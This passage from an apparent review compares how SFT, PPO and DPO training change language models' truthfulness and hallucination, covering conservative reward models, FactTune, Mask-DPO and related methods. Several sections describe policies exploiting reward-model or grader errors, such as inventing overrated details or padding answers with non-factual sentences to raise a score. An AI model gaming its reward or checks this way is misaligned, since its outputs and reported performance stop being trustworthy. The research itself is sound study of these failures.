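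Li and colleagues suggest that the data contained too little about truth to preserve truthfulness. They also propose that the helpfulness half of the data made the models more willing to accept what users say. If so, the models would also be more willing to accept a false premise. In an early version of the paper, they asked each model whether it agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about groups of people. The largest Pythia model leaned towards "yes" on 37.5% of them before any of this training, 86.0% after SFT, 80.1% after DPO and 100% after PPO.

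The early version also gives TruthfulQA accuracy for each algorithm:

| Model | Before training | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 36.8% | 13.8% | 10.2% | 34.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37.9% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 30.5% |

Different starting points probably explain much of DPO's apparent advantage over PPO. Li and colleagues attribute the similarity between PPO and SFT to the fact that PPO starts from the SFT model and is penalized for moving away from it. They don't say this of DPO, and at 2.8 billion parameters the DPO model scored far closer to the untrained model than to the SFT model. If DPO skipped SFT in those runs, it avoided the step that caused most of the loss in truthfulness. PPO lowered scores by only 3.6 and 1.4 points beyond the loss from SFT.

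The test itself also has problems. Li and colleagues showed the model a question with about five possible answers and asked it to repeat the correct one. Guessing would score about 20%, but two of the Pythia 2.8B results are well below that. Two much smaller Pythia models scored 0.0% after SFT, so they must have been failing to repeat any of the options correctly. A model can score below chance on TruthfulQA by choosing popular falsehoods, but that can hardly explain a score of zero.

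The final version leaves out models that small for this reason. It reports that before training, the remaining models repeated one of the options 92% to 100% of the time. That doesn't show whether SFT on chatty replies made them worse at following the format. If it did, some of the measured loss of truthfulness would be a failure to follow the format. Even the sample output in the paper is ambiguous, since the model gives the number of the correct option followed by the text of a wrong one.

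The reward model used for PPO matched the human label 69% of the time, which is normal for such data. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of labellers whose data it had not been trained on with 69.6% accuracy, and InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The learning rates are a greater concern. Li and colleagues took recommended settings from existing software, and for the two largest models they used a rate of 0.00000002 at every stage. *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the third experiment, used a rate 25 times higher for DPO and 50 times higher for PPO. With steps that small, PPO and DPO may have had little chance to change the models SFT had produced. But SFT still did harm with the same learning rate, so the finding that it was the main cause can't simply be dismissed.

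### PPO against DPO on identical data

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the algorithms more carefully. Every run started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT version of Meta's Llama 2. For each of five preference datasets, the researchers trained one model with DPO and one with PPO, using the same data for PPO's reward model and prompts. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs so that size wouldn't distort the comparison, though the smallest, Chatbot Arena, had only 20,465.

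PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across all the tests. It led by 1.3 points in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the truthfulness score is the share of answers that two trained classifiers judged both truthful and informative. The SFT model scored 56.6 on this measure.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | DPO | PPO | PPO minus DPO |
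|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | votes on a question-and-answer site | 56.2 | 54.2 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | volunteers comparing chatbots | 58.5 | 55.8 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers | 60.0 | 58.0 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | AI judgements | 68.1 | 60.1 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, rating several qualities separately | 69.3 | 71.5 | +2.2 |

Nectar accounts for most of the average gap. Without it, PPO is only 1.1 points behind. The five differences are also weak evidence of a general rule because they are so uneven, and a paired t-test on them gives a p-value of about 0.2. The researchers reported that PPO's overall lead was significant, but that test doesn't cover truthfulness. PPO's lead in safety is also uneven, coming entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO did badly.

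The paper doesn't explain the truthfulness gap. Its other results do allow some checks on possible explanations, starting with the reward model. A poor one would hurt only PPO. The researchers repeated the comparison on UltraFeedback with Llama 3 8B, a newer model, and tried reward models of two sizes:

| Starting model | SFT | DPO | PPO, smaller reward model | PPO, 70B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
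| Tülu 2 13B | 56.6 | 69.3 | 71.5 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.2 | 71.4 | 69.6 | 72.8 |

With Llama 3, PPO was 1.8 points behind DPO when it used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 1.4 points ahead when it used the large one. This fits the account by Shi and colleagues, in which PPO does worse than DPO when the reward model is the weak part, but it does not prove it, because these are single runs and the differences are small. The researchers also did not try the large reward model on Nectar alone, where the gap most needs explaining.

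DPO also trained harder than PPO, which could explain the results on Nectar but not those on Chatbot Arena or UltraFeedback. DPO made three passes over the data with a β of 0.01, while PPO made one pass with a stricter β of 0.05. On Nectar, DPO gained 11.5 points in truthfulness but lost 6.1 in coding, as one might expect of a model that had moved far from its starting point. PPO gained 3.5 points in truthfulness and kept its coding ability. On Chatbot Arena, however, DPO raised truthfulness by 1.9 points and PPO lowered it by 0.8, whereas lighter training should have produced a smaller rise. On UltraFeedback, PPO gained more than DPO despite its stricter β.

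The choice of feedback dataset mattered more than the choice of algorithm, changing truthfulness scores by up to 13 points under DPO and 17 under PPO. Both algorithms did best with UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated each answer on separate qualities, including truthfulness. This makes it a less pure measure of general preference than the other four datasets. Training with DPO on UltraFeedback's single overall score, instead of the average of the separate ratings, gave a truthfulness score of 67.6 instead of 69.3.

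The amount of data mattered too. With 500,000 StackExchange pairs instead of 60,908, DPO's score rose from 56.2 to 67.4. With all 158,530 pairs of HH-RLHF, it rose from 60.0 to 65.6. Tripling the number of Nectar pairs barely changed the score. The main comparison therefore used some datasets at sizes where DPO had not yet made most of its gain, and it doesn't show how PPO would have done with more data.

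PPO was also sensitive to its training prompts. When some of the UltraFeedback prompts were replaced with mathematics and coding questions, with the same large reward model, Llama 3's truthfulness dropped from 72.8 to 62.4 and its reasoning score fell by 20 points. Tülu 2 lost only 1.3 points of truthfulness after the same change. Because only one model dropped that much, the cause may just be a failed training run, but the drop is larger than any gap between PPO and DPO in the five-dataset comparison.

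### Better answers without more knowledge

The models' large gains on TruthfulQA did not come from learning more facts. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The SFT model scored 55.4, and after DPO on any of 14 preference datasets, the score stayed within a point of that, even where truthfulness rose by 12 points. PPO also left it almost unchanged. The paper concludes that preference training on existing data improves a model's style and conversational ability more than it teaches new facts.

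Results from parts of UltraFeedback support the same conclusion. DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers written by weak models raised truthfulness to 60.5, slightly above the 58.9 reached with answers written by strong models. If the model had been learning facts from the answers, one would expect the strong models' answers to help more. Another run used only pairs built from TruthfulQA's own questions, which the researchers had left out of the main dataset. The score ended at 55.7, just below where it started. With only 811 such pairs, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that seeing the test questions did not help raise the score.

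OpenAI similarly thought that InstructGPT's training after pretraining mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. That training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. A model may have read both that coughing stops heart attacks and that it doesn't, and preference training can make it more likely to say that it doesn't. Preference training is much less likely to supply a birthday the model never learned.

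TruthfulQA is well suited to showing improvements of the first kind because it tests popular misconceptions. None of the three experiments had models write long answers full of obscure facts and then checked each claim. InstructGPT's closed-domain figures come closest to testing whether the model invents details, and preference training looks worst on those figures.

### The same preferences, opposite results

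Two of these experiments used Anthropic's data, with opposite results. Truthfulness fell when Li and colleagues used it. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the data raised Tülu 2's score from 56.6 to 60.0 with DPO and to 58.0 with PPO. The experiments used different models and test formats, and they also used the data differently. Tülu 2 had already learned to follow instructions from other examples, and the researchers used Anthropic's data only to compare answers. Li and colleagues' Pythia and Llama models had no such preparation. If SFT caused most of their drop in truthfulness, the preferences themselves may have done little or no harm.

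In both experiments, DPO usually scored above PPO on TruthfulQA when the feedback was general preference. In the early results from Li and colleagues, though, DPO probably avoided the damage done by SFT, and in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* the order depended on the dataset and the reward model. A lead over PPO also doesn't mean that DPO keeps a model factual, since experiments from 2026 found that ordinary DPO raised hallucination in most of the models tested. A gap of two or three points from one choice of settings is also weak evidence, because Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO's best learning rate differs between chat and fixed benchmarks.

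Even with identical labels, switching from DPO to PPO simultaneously changes the loss function, whether a reward model is used, and whether the model trains on answers it has just generated. Isolating the effect of the loss function would require comparing PPO with online DPO, using the same reward model and tuning both equally well. None of the three experiments did this, so they can show that a particular PPO or DPO recipe made a particular model more or less truthful, but not how much of the difference was due to the algorithm.

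## PPO with a reward model for facts

Developers can score the accuracy of a model's answers directly and train the model on those scores with reinforcement learning, rather than training it on general preferences. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the first author of the PPO paper, argued for this in a lecture on 19 April 2023, available from Berkeley News as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

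### Schulman's argument

Schulman, who called imitation "behaviour cloning", argued that SFT mostly teaches a model how to use facts it absorbed in pretraining. The Decoder's summary of the lecture gives two of his examples. If an example answer says that Star Wars is science fiction, the model learns to state a fact it already has. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer is "Solo". If the model never met that fact in pretraining, this correct answer teaches it to guess when it lacks the facts to answer such questions.

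This makes the model miscalibrated, because it copies the confidence of the person who wrote the example without knowing the fact that justified it. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument in writing and pointed out that a model trained to copy ChatGPT's answers may also learn the opposite error, saying "I don't know" when it knows a fact that ChatGPT did not.

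Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers. Invented answers are usually wrong and score badly, so the model should learn to answer where it tends to be right and abstain elsewhere. This requires the model to have usable information about its own uncertainty, which Schulman thought models do have, at least for simple questions. The model must also sometimes produce "I don't know", because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model produces. Schulman and Goldberg would both teach the phrase by SFT first, then use reinforcement learning to teach when to use it.

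The scores also determine when the model should answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 2, a wrong one −3 and an abstention 0. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns 2p − 3(1 − p) on average, so it should answer only when p is above 60%. A model that can't distinguish questions it has a 90% chance of getting right from those it has a 20% chance of getting right can't apply this rule, and can do no better than always answer or always abstain.

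Schulman had doubts about the scores OpenAI was using because a reward model trained on rankings is a poor measure of how much more correct one answer is than another, and labellers often lack the information to check a claim. He said this training rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right".

A reader of Goldberg's essay objected that the InstructGPT models trained with PPO made things up more often than the SFT models. This result neither contradicts nor supports Goldberg's argument, which covers only questions that a model answers from memory, because it comes from closed-domain tasks, where the prompt supplies the facts.

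### What training on unknown facts does

Later experiments confirmed that SFT on unfamiliar facts can do harm. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* found that a model's tendency to hallucinate rises linearly as it learns new facts this way. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect by training a small Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other facts it knew before training peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the new ones. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

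Kaplan and colleagues doubt that behaviour cloning explains the drop. If the model were learning to answer regardless of what it knows, the subject of the new facts shouldn't matter. They taught models the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes for names. Training on a million realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, whereas codes lowered it by at most 4 points at any scale. They concluded that new facts mainly interfere with similar old ones. A penalty for drifting from the model's earlier output probabilities, much like PPO's KL penalty, reduced the original 15-point loss to about 2 points.

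However, Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to answer that question correctly. Schulman was also concerned with questions the model could never answer, so SFT may both damage existing knowledge through interference and teach the model to guess when it never knew the answer.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, came closer to testing that. For each factual claim in a set of example answers, they asked the untrained Qwen3-4B several differently worded questions to see whether it could recall the claim. They then built three training sets that differed in the share of known claims, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The resulting models wrote biographies of 500 people:

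| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first refused often. That fits Schulman's account, since refusals can show where a model's knowledge ends only if the answers stick to what it knows. The improvement also came with a good deal less detail, with 37% fewer supported claims than with the half-known set.

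The same paper weakens the case that factuality requires reinforcement learning. Goldberg thought it was necessary because trainers can't know which facts a model has learned, but Becker and colleagues found out by questioning the model. They then used SFT alone to train it on the original example answers, minus the claims it couldn't recall. Precision on biographies rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, although the model refused 252 of the 500 requests. The procedure takes a lot of compute because it requires many questions for every training answer.

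Later training stages other than PPO can also change this behaviour. Becker and colleagues also tested the published versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. Its precision on biographies was 30.7% after SFT, 45.7% after DPO and 51.8% after a final stage of reinforcement learning, while refusals rose from 9 to 200 to 229. Most of the change came with DPO, but each stage built on the last, so this isn't a fair comparison of the algorithms.

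### PPO on unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) generalized Schulman's account in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* and tested it with PPO. When a model can't work out the answers to some training questions, it can still reduce its loss by learning the response that does best on average across them. They call this response a "blind guess" and predicted that the model would give it whenever it was later asked an unfamiliar question.

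After SFT, a model's blind guesses follow the mix of answers in the unfamiliar training examples. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, labelling half of the unfamiliar ones B and half C. As new questions became less familiar, the model's answers moved towards an even split between B and C. On TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, labelling the unfamiliar examples "I don't know" taught the model to abstain on unfamiliar questions. When they assigned the same number of these labels at random, the model's abstentions no longer depended on familiarity.

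Under PPO, what a model does when it doesn't know the answer depends on the reward. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, and tried both −3 and 0 for abstaining. A random choice among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As predicted, models guessed more on unfamiliar questions when abstaining scored −3 and abstained more when it scored 0. SFT had already taught the starting models to abstain in 40% to 50% of cases, so PPO had abstentions to reinforce.

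### When the reward model doesn't know either

In those tests, a program could compare each answer with the correct one. Long answers need a fact-checker such as FActScore, but Kang and colleagues considered it too slow and expensive to run on every answer that PPO samples. They instead trained a reward model to predict FActScore's verdicts.

But a reward model is also a language model with gaps in its knowledge, so it too guesses blindly about unfamiliar claims. If the unfamiliar claims in its training data were mostly true, it will tend to rate other unfamiliar claims as true. Suppose a policy invents a detail about an obscure person that has a 10% chance of being right. If a true fact earns 2 points and a false one loses 3, the detail is worth −2.5 on average. A reward model that puts the chance at 70% scores it at +0.5, so the policy learns to include it and to invent more details like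 it. One that puts the chance at 20% scores it at −2, so the policy learns to leave it out. A reward model that rates claims too low may also lead the policy to omit true details.

Kang and colleagues wanted a conservative reward model, which gives low scores to claims it can't assess. They compared it with a standard reward model on writing short biographies and describing the premise of a book or film. They first trained Llama 2 7B by SFT on the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles about 104,539 people and 10,000 books and films. They then trained that model further with PPO, using the same prompts.

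For each task, both reward models also started from Llama 2 7B and learned from 10,000 examples labelled by FActScore. They differed only in where the answers came from:

- The standard reward model learned from answers by GPT-3.5. These can include true claims that Llama 2 has no way of recognising, so the reward model learns that unfamiliar claims are often true.
- The conservative reward model learned from Llama 2's own answers after SFT. When Llama 2 writes about something unfamiliar it is usually wrong, so the reward model learns that unfamiliar claims are usually false.

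On held-out answers about obscure subjects, the standard model greatly overestimated the reward and the conservative one did not. The difference carried over to the policies:

| Training | True facts, biographies | True facts, plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| PPO, standard reward model | 50% | 54% |
| PPO, conservative reward model | 59% | 80% |

Kang and colleagues graph the numbers of true and false facts but don't list totals. The two PPO models stated about the same number of true facts, at least as many as the SFT model, but the conservative one stated far fewer false facts at every level of familiarity. For plot summaries, the percentages imply roughly 12 false facts for every 10 true ones after SFT, 9 with the standard reward model and 2.5 with the conservative one.

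For example, the film *Cannonball Run II* had three mentions in the pretraining text. The SFT model produced a made-up opening in which one character dies and another is arrested. The PPO model with the conservative reward described the film only as a cross-country car race. The same model still gave a detailed and accurate answer about *Home Alone*, which had over 14,000 mentions.

PPO with the standard reward model improved biographies by only three points over SFT, so the reward model's training data mattered more than the switch to PPO. Conservatism may not explain the whole gain, though. Llama 2's own answers also resemble the ones the reward model scores during PPO, and a reward model is usually more accurate on the kind of answer it was trained on. Removing the unfamiliar true claims from the GPT-3.5 data would have helped separate the two effects. FActScore also supplied both the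 training labels and the final grades, so the policy could have gained from any consistent mistakes in FActScore. The target answers were one sentence long, which is much easier than a full biography.

### How PPO finds a reward model's mistakes

PPO can make a rare answer common if the reward model overrates it. Suppose an invented biography has a 1% chance under the reference model, and the reward model wrongly scores it 5 and scores every other answer 0. With β at 1, the exact solution multiplies the invented answer's weight by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability to 60%. Testing the reward model on answers from the reference model would barely reveal the mistake, since it affects only one answer in a hundred.

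Offline DPO does not search in this way, but it also has no reward model that one could retrain to be conservative. If the judge that labeled the pairs has the same gaps in knowledge, it will sometimes label an invented detail as better than an honest omission, and DPO will train the model directly on those labels. The pairs themselves then have to be corrected. Even correct labels can recreate the Han Solo problem if the preferred answer contains facts the model doesn't know.

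Later work on reward models mostly supports Kang and colleagues' concern. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that PPO can give significantly worse results when the reward model and the policy are built on different base models, even if the reward model scores well on a benchmark. This is consistent with the two needing to share knowledge, although models built on the same base model share more than facts. On the benchmark's factuality questions, which ask for the one accurate answer out of four, the leading reward models of mid-2025 were right about 67% to 87% of the time, so even the best made many mistakes that PPO could exploit.

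Other researchers have made reward models cautious in different ways. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adds a second round of training that teaches the reward model to give the policy's own answers low scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea without PPO. It has a model write several answers, subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that are unusual for the model, and returns the highest-scoring one.

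Later results qualify Schulman's broader hope for reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports much higher hallucination rates on three benchmarks after large-scale reinforcement learning, or after SFT on long worked reasoning. It suggests that rewards based only on whether the final answer is correct may be the cause. Such a reward can teach a model to guess if it scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer, as happened with Kang and colleagues' model. During training, *KARL* (2026) estimates what the model knows from how often it answers a question correctly, and adjusts the reward for abstaining accordingly.

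Another way to deal with gaps in the reward model's knowledge is to look the facts up. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) checks each sampled answer against retrieved documents and marks it pass or fail. It reports that this reduced hallucination more effectively than SFT or DPO. This suggests that direct checking, which Kang and colleagues had ruled out as too expensive, is worthwhile.

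## DPO on answers labelled for factual accuracy

DPO uses only the ranking of the two answers in each pair, so one can train a model for factuality by changing the labels without changing the algorithm. Checking with FActScore, which Kang and colleagues thought too slow for PPO, is practical for DPO because it scores a fixed set of answers only once. The hard part is choosing what to base the labels on, since most long answers are partly true.

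### Ranking whole answers

The simplest option is to prefer the answer with the higher share of true claims, as Tian and colleagues did in their method, FactTune. They sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people from Llama-1-7B and scored each biography for accuracy. They then paired the biographies of each person and preferred the higher-scoring one in each pair. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so this gave 13,320 pairs, less any ties. A second dataset had six answers to each of six questions about each of 150 medical conditions. Before DPO, the model went through SFT on all the sampled answers, including the inaccurate ones.

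One version of FactTune takes its scores from FActScore, while another scores claims without an outside source. In the second version, GPT-3.5 turns each claim in a biography into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of the 20 answers that match the most common one, and the biography's score is the average over its claims.

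Suppose the question is when Ma was born, and 14 of the model's 20 answers are 1955 and six are 1953. The biography's claim scores 0.7 whichever year it gives, because the score depends on the question and not on the biography's answer. These labels therefore teach the model to write about matters on which it answers consistently. This improves accuracy only as far as consistent answers tend to be correct, since a misconception that the model repeats in all 20 answers scores 1.0.

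Tian and colleagues first reported results on 59 people whom they had kept out of training. The version published in 2024 used 125 people, and its figures differ somewhat. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, with counts per biography:

| Model | Precision, 2023 | Errors, 2023 | Precision, 2024 | Errors, 2024 | Supported claims, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1% | 5.19 | 68.7% | 6.49 | 13.47 |
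| Llama-2-Chat | 74.8% | 6.41 | 77.4% | 6.30 | 21.41 |
| FactTune, FActScore labels | 89.5% | 2.00 | 88.0% | 2.76 | 19.32 |
| FactTune, consistency labels | 84.6% | 2.06 | 78.3% | 3.51 | 11.74 |

DPO with FActScore labels cut errors to less than half of the SFT model's and increased the number of supported claims. With consistency labels, the model stated fewer supported claims than the SFT model, as one would expect if it had learned to avoid topics it was unsure about. For the medical answers, FActScore labels raised precision from 62.7% after SFT to 80.9% in the 2024 version, compared with 61.9% for Llama-2-Chat. In the 2023 version, precision rose from 63.5% to 78.3%, compared with 63.6% for Llama-2-Chat.

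Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to label the training answers and to grade the results, so the model might have learned to score well without becoming more accurate. To test this, they paid people to count the facts and errors in answers by Llama-1-7B, using the relevant Wikipedia article. By the human count, accuracy on biographies rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 26 points, compared with 25 by FActScore. Accuracy on medical answers rose from 66.2% to 83.8%, a gain of 18 points, compared with 27 by FActScore. Most of the improvement was therefore real, though FActScore overstated the gain on medical answers.

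The answers also changed in tone. GPT-4 rated the FActScore-trained model less conversational than the SFT model in 77.5% of 40 comparisons for Llama 1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama 2. Sentences became simpler, and facts sometimes came in an odd order. A biography of the businessman Mukesh Ambani gave his net worth before his birth. When Tian and colleagues later compared 100 answers, GPT-4 rated the FActScore-trained model more fluent than the SFT model only 33% of the time, compared with 75% for the consistency-trained model. Training for facts therefore doesn't always make answers stiff, but labels that record only accuracy don't train the model to stay pleasant or helpful.

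### Why beating Llama-2-Chat is not beating PPO

FactTune and Llama-2-Chat differ in algorithm, objective and data, and any of these could account for the gap in the table, so the result does not show that DPO is better than PPO. Meta used PPO in training Llama-2-Chat, with feedback from people who judged helpfulness and safety across all sorts of conversation. FactTune used DPO with feedback from a fact-checker, and it trained on the same kind of prompt that appeared in the test. Comparing the algorithms would require running PPO with FActScore as the reward, which Tian and colleagues did not do.

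"Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality" also applied FactTune to Llama-2-Chat. Precision on biographies rose from 77.4% to 82.1%, and errors fell from 6.30 to 4.38. On medical questions, precision rose from 61.9% to 66.7%. Factual labels therefore still help a model that has already been through RLHF, but the gain is less than half as large as the gain over the SFT model. This experiment did not test whether PPO would have made better use of the same labels. Fairer comparisons came later, when researchers trained models online on the same kind of score.

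### Credit for single sentences

A biography in which 80% of the claims are true can easily be the more accurate of a pair, and DPO then makes all of it more likely, including the false claims. This happens because an answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, each given the sentences before it, so an update that raises the total can raise any of them. DPO likewise makes the true sentences of a rejected answer less likely, along with the false ones.

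Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, dealt with this by leaving the misleading sentences out of the loss. A model called ANAH-v2, built to detect hallucinations, first marks each sentence as true or false. The loss then becomes

loss = −log sigmoid( β × T − β × F )

where T is the sum of log(policy probability / reference probability) over the true sentences of the preferred answer, and F is the same sum over the false sentences of the rejected one.

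Take two answers about Canberra, each with three sentences. Two are true in the preferred answer and one in the rejected answer. Suppose that after some training the log-ratios are as follows:

| Answer | Sentence | True? | Log-ratio | Counts in the masked loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Canberra is the capital of Australia. | yes | +0.3 | yes |
| Preferred | Its site was chosen in 1908. | yes | +0.1 | yes |
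| Preferred | It lies on the coast. | no | +0.4 | no |
| Rejected | Canberra is an inland city. | yes | −0.5 | no |
| Rejected | It is the largest city in Australia. | no | −0.1 | yes |
| Rejected | It was founded in 1788. | no | −0.2 | yes |

Ordinary DPO counts every sentence in both answers. The preferred answer's log-probability has risen by 0.8 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 0.8, so the gap is 1.6. With β at 0.5, the loss is −log sigmoid(0.8), or 0.37. But 0.9 of that gap, more than half, comes from teaching the model that Canberra is on the coast. The masked loss counts only a rise of 0.4 and a fall of 0.3, so the gap is 0.7 and the loss is 0.53. Training therefore continues on the four sentences that are useful to train on.

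The mask removes a wrong training signal but doesn't supply the right one, so training on this pair does not teach the model to make "It lies on the coast" less likely. The sentence also stays in the context for any true sentence that follows it. A sentence that mixes a true claim with a false one gets a single mark for both. Gu and colleagues expect finer marks to work better, but say that no annotator yet provides them.

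They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, with about 8,000 training questions and 177 test questions on other topics. For each training question they sampled 32 answers and paired the most accurate with the least accurate. On the test, Mask-DPO scored 77.5%, compared with 56.8% for FactTune. That 20.7-point lead combines two changes, because Gu and colleagues' version of FactTune used FActScore to label its pairs. They also ran ordinary DPO with ANAH-v2's labels, which separates the two:

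| Training | Labels from | Score by ANAH-v2 | Score by FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| FactTune | FActScore | 56.8% | 22.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | ANAH-v2 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | ANAH-v2 | 77.5% | 25.6% |

On ANAH-v2's scores, changing the labeller added 11.6 points and the mask added 9.1. But ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data for the last two rows. On FActScore, the total lead over FactTune is 2.9 points, with 0.8 from the new labeller and 2.1 from the mask. The mask therefore helps on both measures, but most of the new labeller's benefit disappears under FActScore.

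ANAH-v2 also counts a sentence with no factual content as correct, so a model can raise its score by padding. For example, Mask-DPO's model ended one of the paper's sample answers by saying it hoped the explanation was useful. The model also said less after training. On biographies, which it had not trained on, its FActScore precision was 39.4%, compared with 38.0% for FactTune's model and 30.3% for the untrained model. But it made only 12.2 supported claims per biography, compared with 15.9 for FactTune's model and 16.8 for the untrained model.

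One of Gu and colleagues' side experiments bears on Schulman's argument about unfamiliar facts. They let the model read a reference document while writing the preferred answers, but not the rejected ones. The preferred answers should have been more accurate, but training on them lowered the score by ten points, to 39.4%. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between the two prompts. After training, the model wrote more than twice as many sentences, with nearly twice as many correct ones and almost three times as many false ones. This suggests, more specifically, that it learned to write as fully as a model that can read the document, without having the document itself. Training on pairs sampled from a different model, InternLM2-7B, also worked less well than training on the model's own pairs, giving a score of 59.4%.

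It is harder to tell whether such training changes what a model knows. Gu and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers to each question and kept the best. The untrained model reached 81.0% and the trained one 94.1%. Because the gap persists even with many samples, they take it as evidence that training changed the model's knowledge. But the untrained model's best answer out of 16 scored 73.4%, slightly above the trained model's average of 70.7% for single answers under the same sampling. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the model routinely giving answers it could already give occasionally. A model that makes fewer and safer claims would also keep its lead no matter how many answers were sampled.

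### Beyond the training topics

Tian and colleagues found that training a model for accuracy on one subject also improves its accuracy on another, though by less. Training Llama-2-Chat on biographies raised its precision on medical questions from 61.9% to 63.5%, and training it on medical questions raised its precision on biographies from 77.4% to 79.6%. Each gain was less than half the gain from training on the tested subject. Variety in the training topics seems to help. Gu and colleagues' model scored 69.0% when trained on 2,682 questions that each covered a different topic, but 65.0% when the same number of questions covered only 894 topics, with three questions on each.

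The transfer can also be harmful. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on about 2,800 pairs of biographies labelled by FActScore, then tested it on other tasks. One task used questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein received the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (his was the 1921 prize).

| Test | Untrained | DPO on biographies | With single-fact pairs added |
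|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (precision) | 86.4% | 91.9% | 90.7% |
| Open-ended questions (precision) | 69.1% | 72.3% | 69.5% |
| Questions with a false premise (accuracy) | 82.9% | 56.0% | 67.3% |
| Short factual questions (accuracy) | 74.3% | 70.2% | 77.3% |
| Average | 78.2% | 72.6% | 76.2% |

The model's score rose by less than six points on biographies but fell by 27 points on false premises. Training only on requests for biographies of real people may make a model less likely to object to a false premise, because those requests never call for an objection. The effect depends on the model, however. Llama 2 7B started out poor at spotting false premises and improved from 23.0% to 36.2%.

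Yuan and colleagues think the transfer is weak because training barely changes how the model answers questions on other subjects. They compared the words that Llama 2 chose before and after training, and found less than a third as many changes in open-ended answers as in biographies. This explanation fits the small gains on open-ended questions, but it can't explain Llama 3's results on false premises, where the model's behaviour changed a good deal.

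Their remedy, atomic preference tuning, adds pairs that each cover a single fact instead of masking the old pairs. They split the biographies into claims and asked the model several times whether each claim was true. When its answers were inconsistent, the correct verdict became the preferred answer and the wrong one the rejected answer. This restricts training to facts the model partly knows, which avoids teaching it to assert what it doesn't know. Adding 2,063 such pairs recovered some of the accuracy lost on false premises, perhaps because judging statements trains the model to notice false ones. In a control experiment, pairs made from trivia questions about the same celebrities helped just as much with short factual questions but lowered accuracy on false premises to 50.2%.

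Even so, the average with DPO stayed below the untrained model's. Yuan and colleagues tried four other loss functions on the same mixture of pairs, and three of them produced averages above the untrained model's, the best at 81.9%. The results here evidently depend on the loss function as well as the labels.

### Reversing preferences for false answers

FactTune, Mask-DPO and atomic preference tuning all build their pairs from scratch. Most developers already have a large set of general preferences, and some of the labels in it favour a confident falsehood, like the misled judge who preferred Sydney to Canberra. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, set out to repair such a dataset. Their method, F-DPO, marks each answer as factual (0) or hallucinated (1). If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected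 one is factual, the two swap places. F-DPO then trains with the loss

loss = −log sigmoid( β × (m − λ × d) )

where m is the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer, as in ordinary DPO. The value of d is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated, and 0 if both answers have the same mark. The constant λ is the margin, by which m must exceed zero before the loss treats the pair as even. Pairs with matching marks keep their original order and the ordinary DPO loss, so the model can go on learning about style and helpfulness from them.

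Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100, which is enormous. Its effect shows up in the weight that multiplies the gradient of each pair, sigmoid(β × (λ × d − m)). If β is 0.1, a common choice, the weight for a pair with one true and one false answer is:

| Margin λ | Weight at the start (m = 0) | Weight once m = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.95 |
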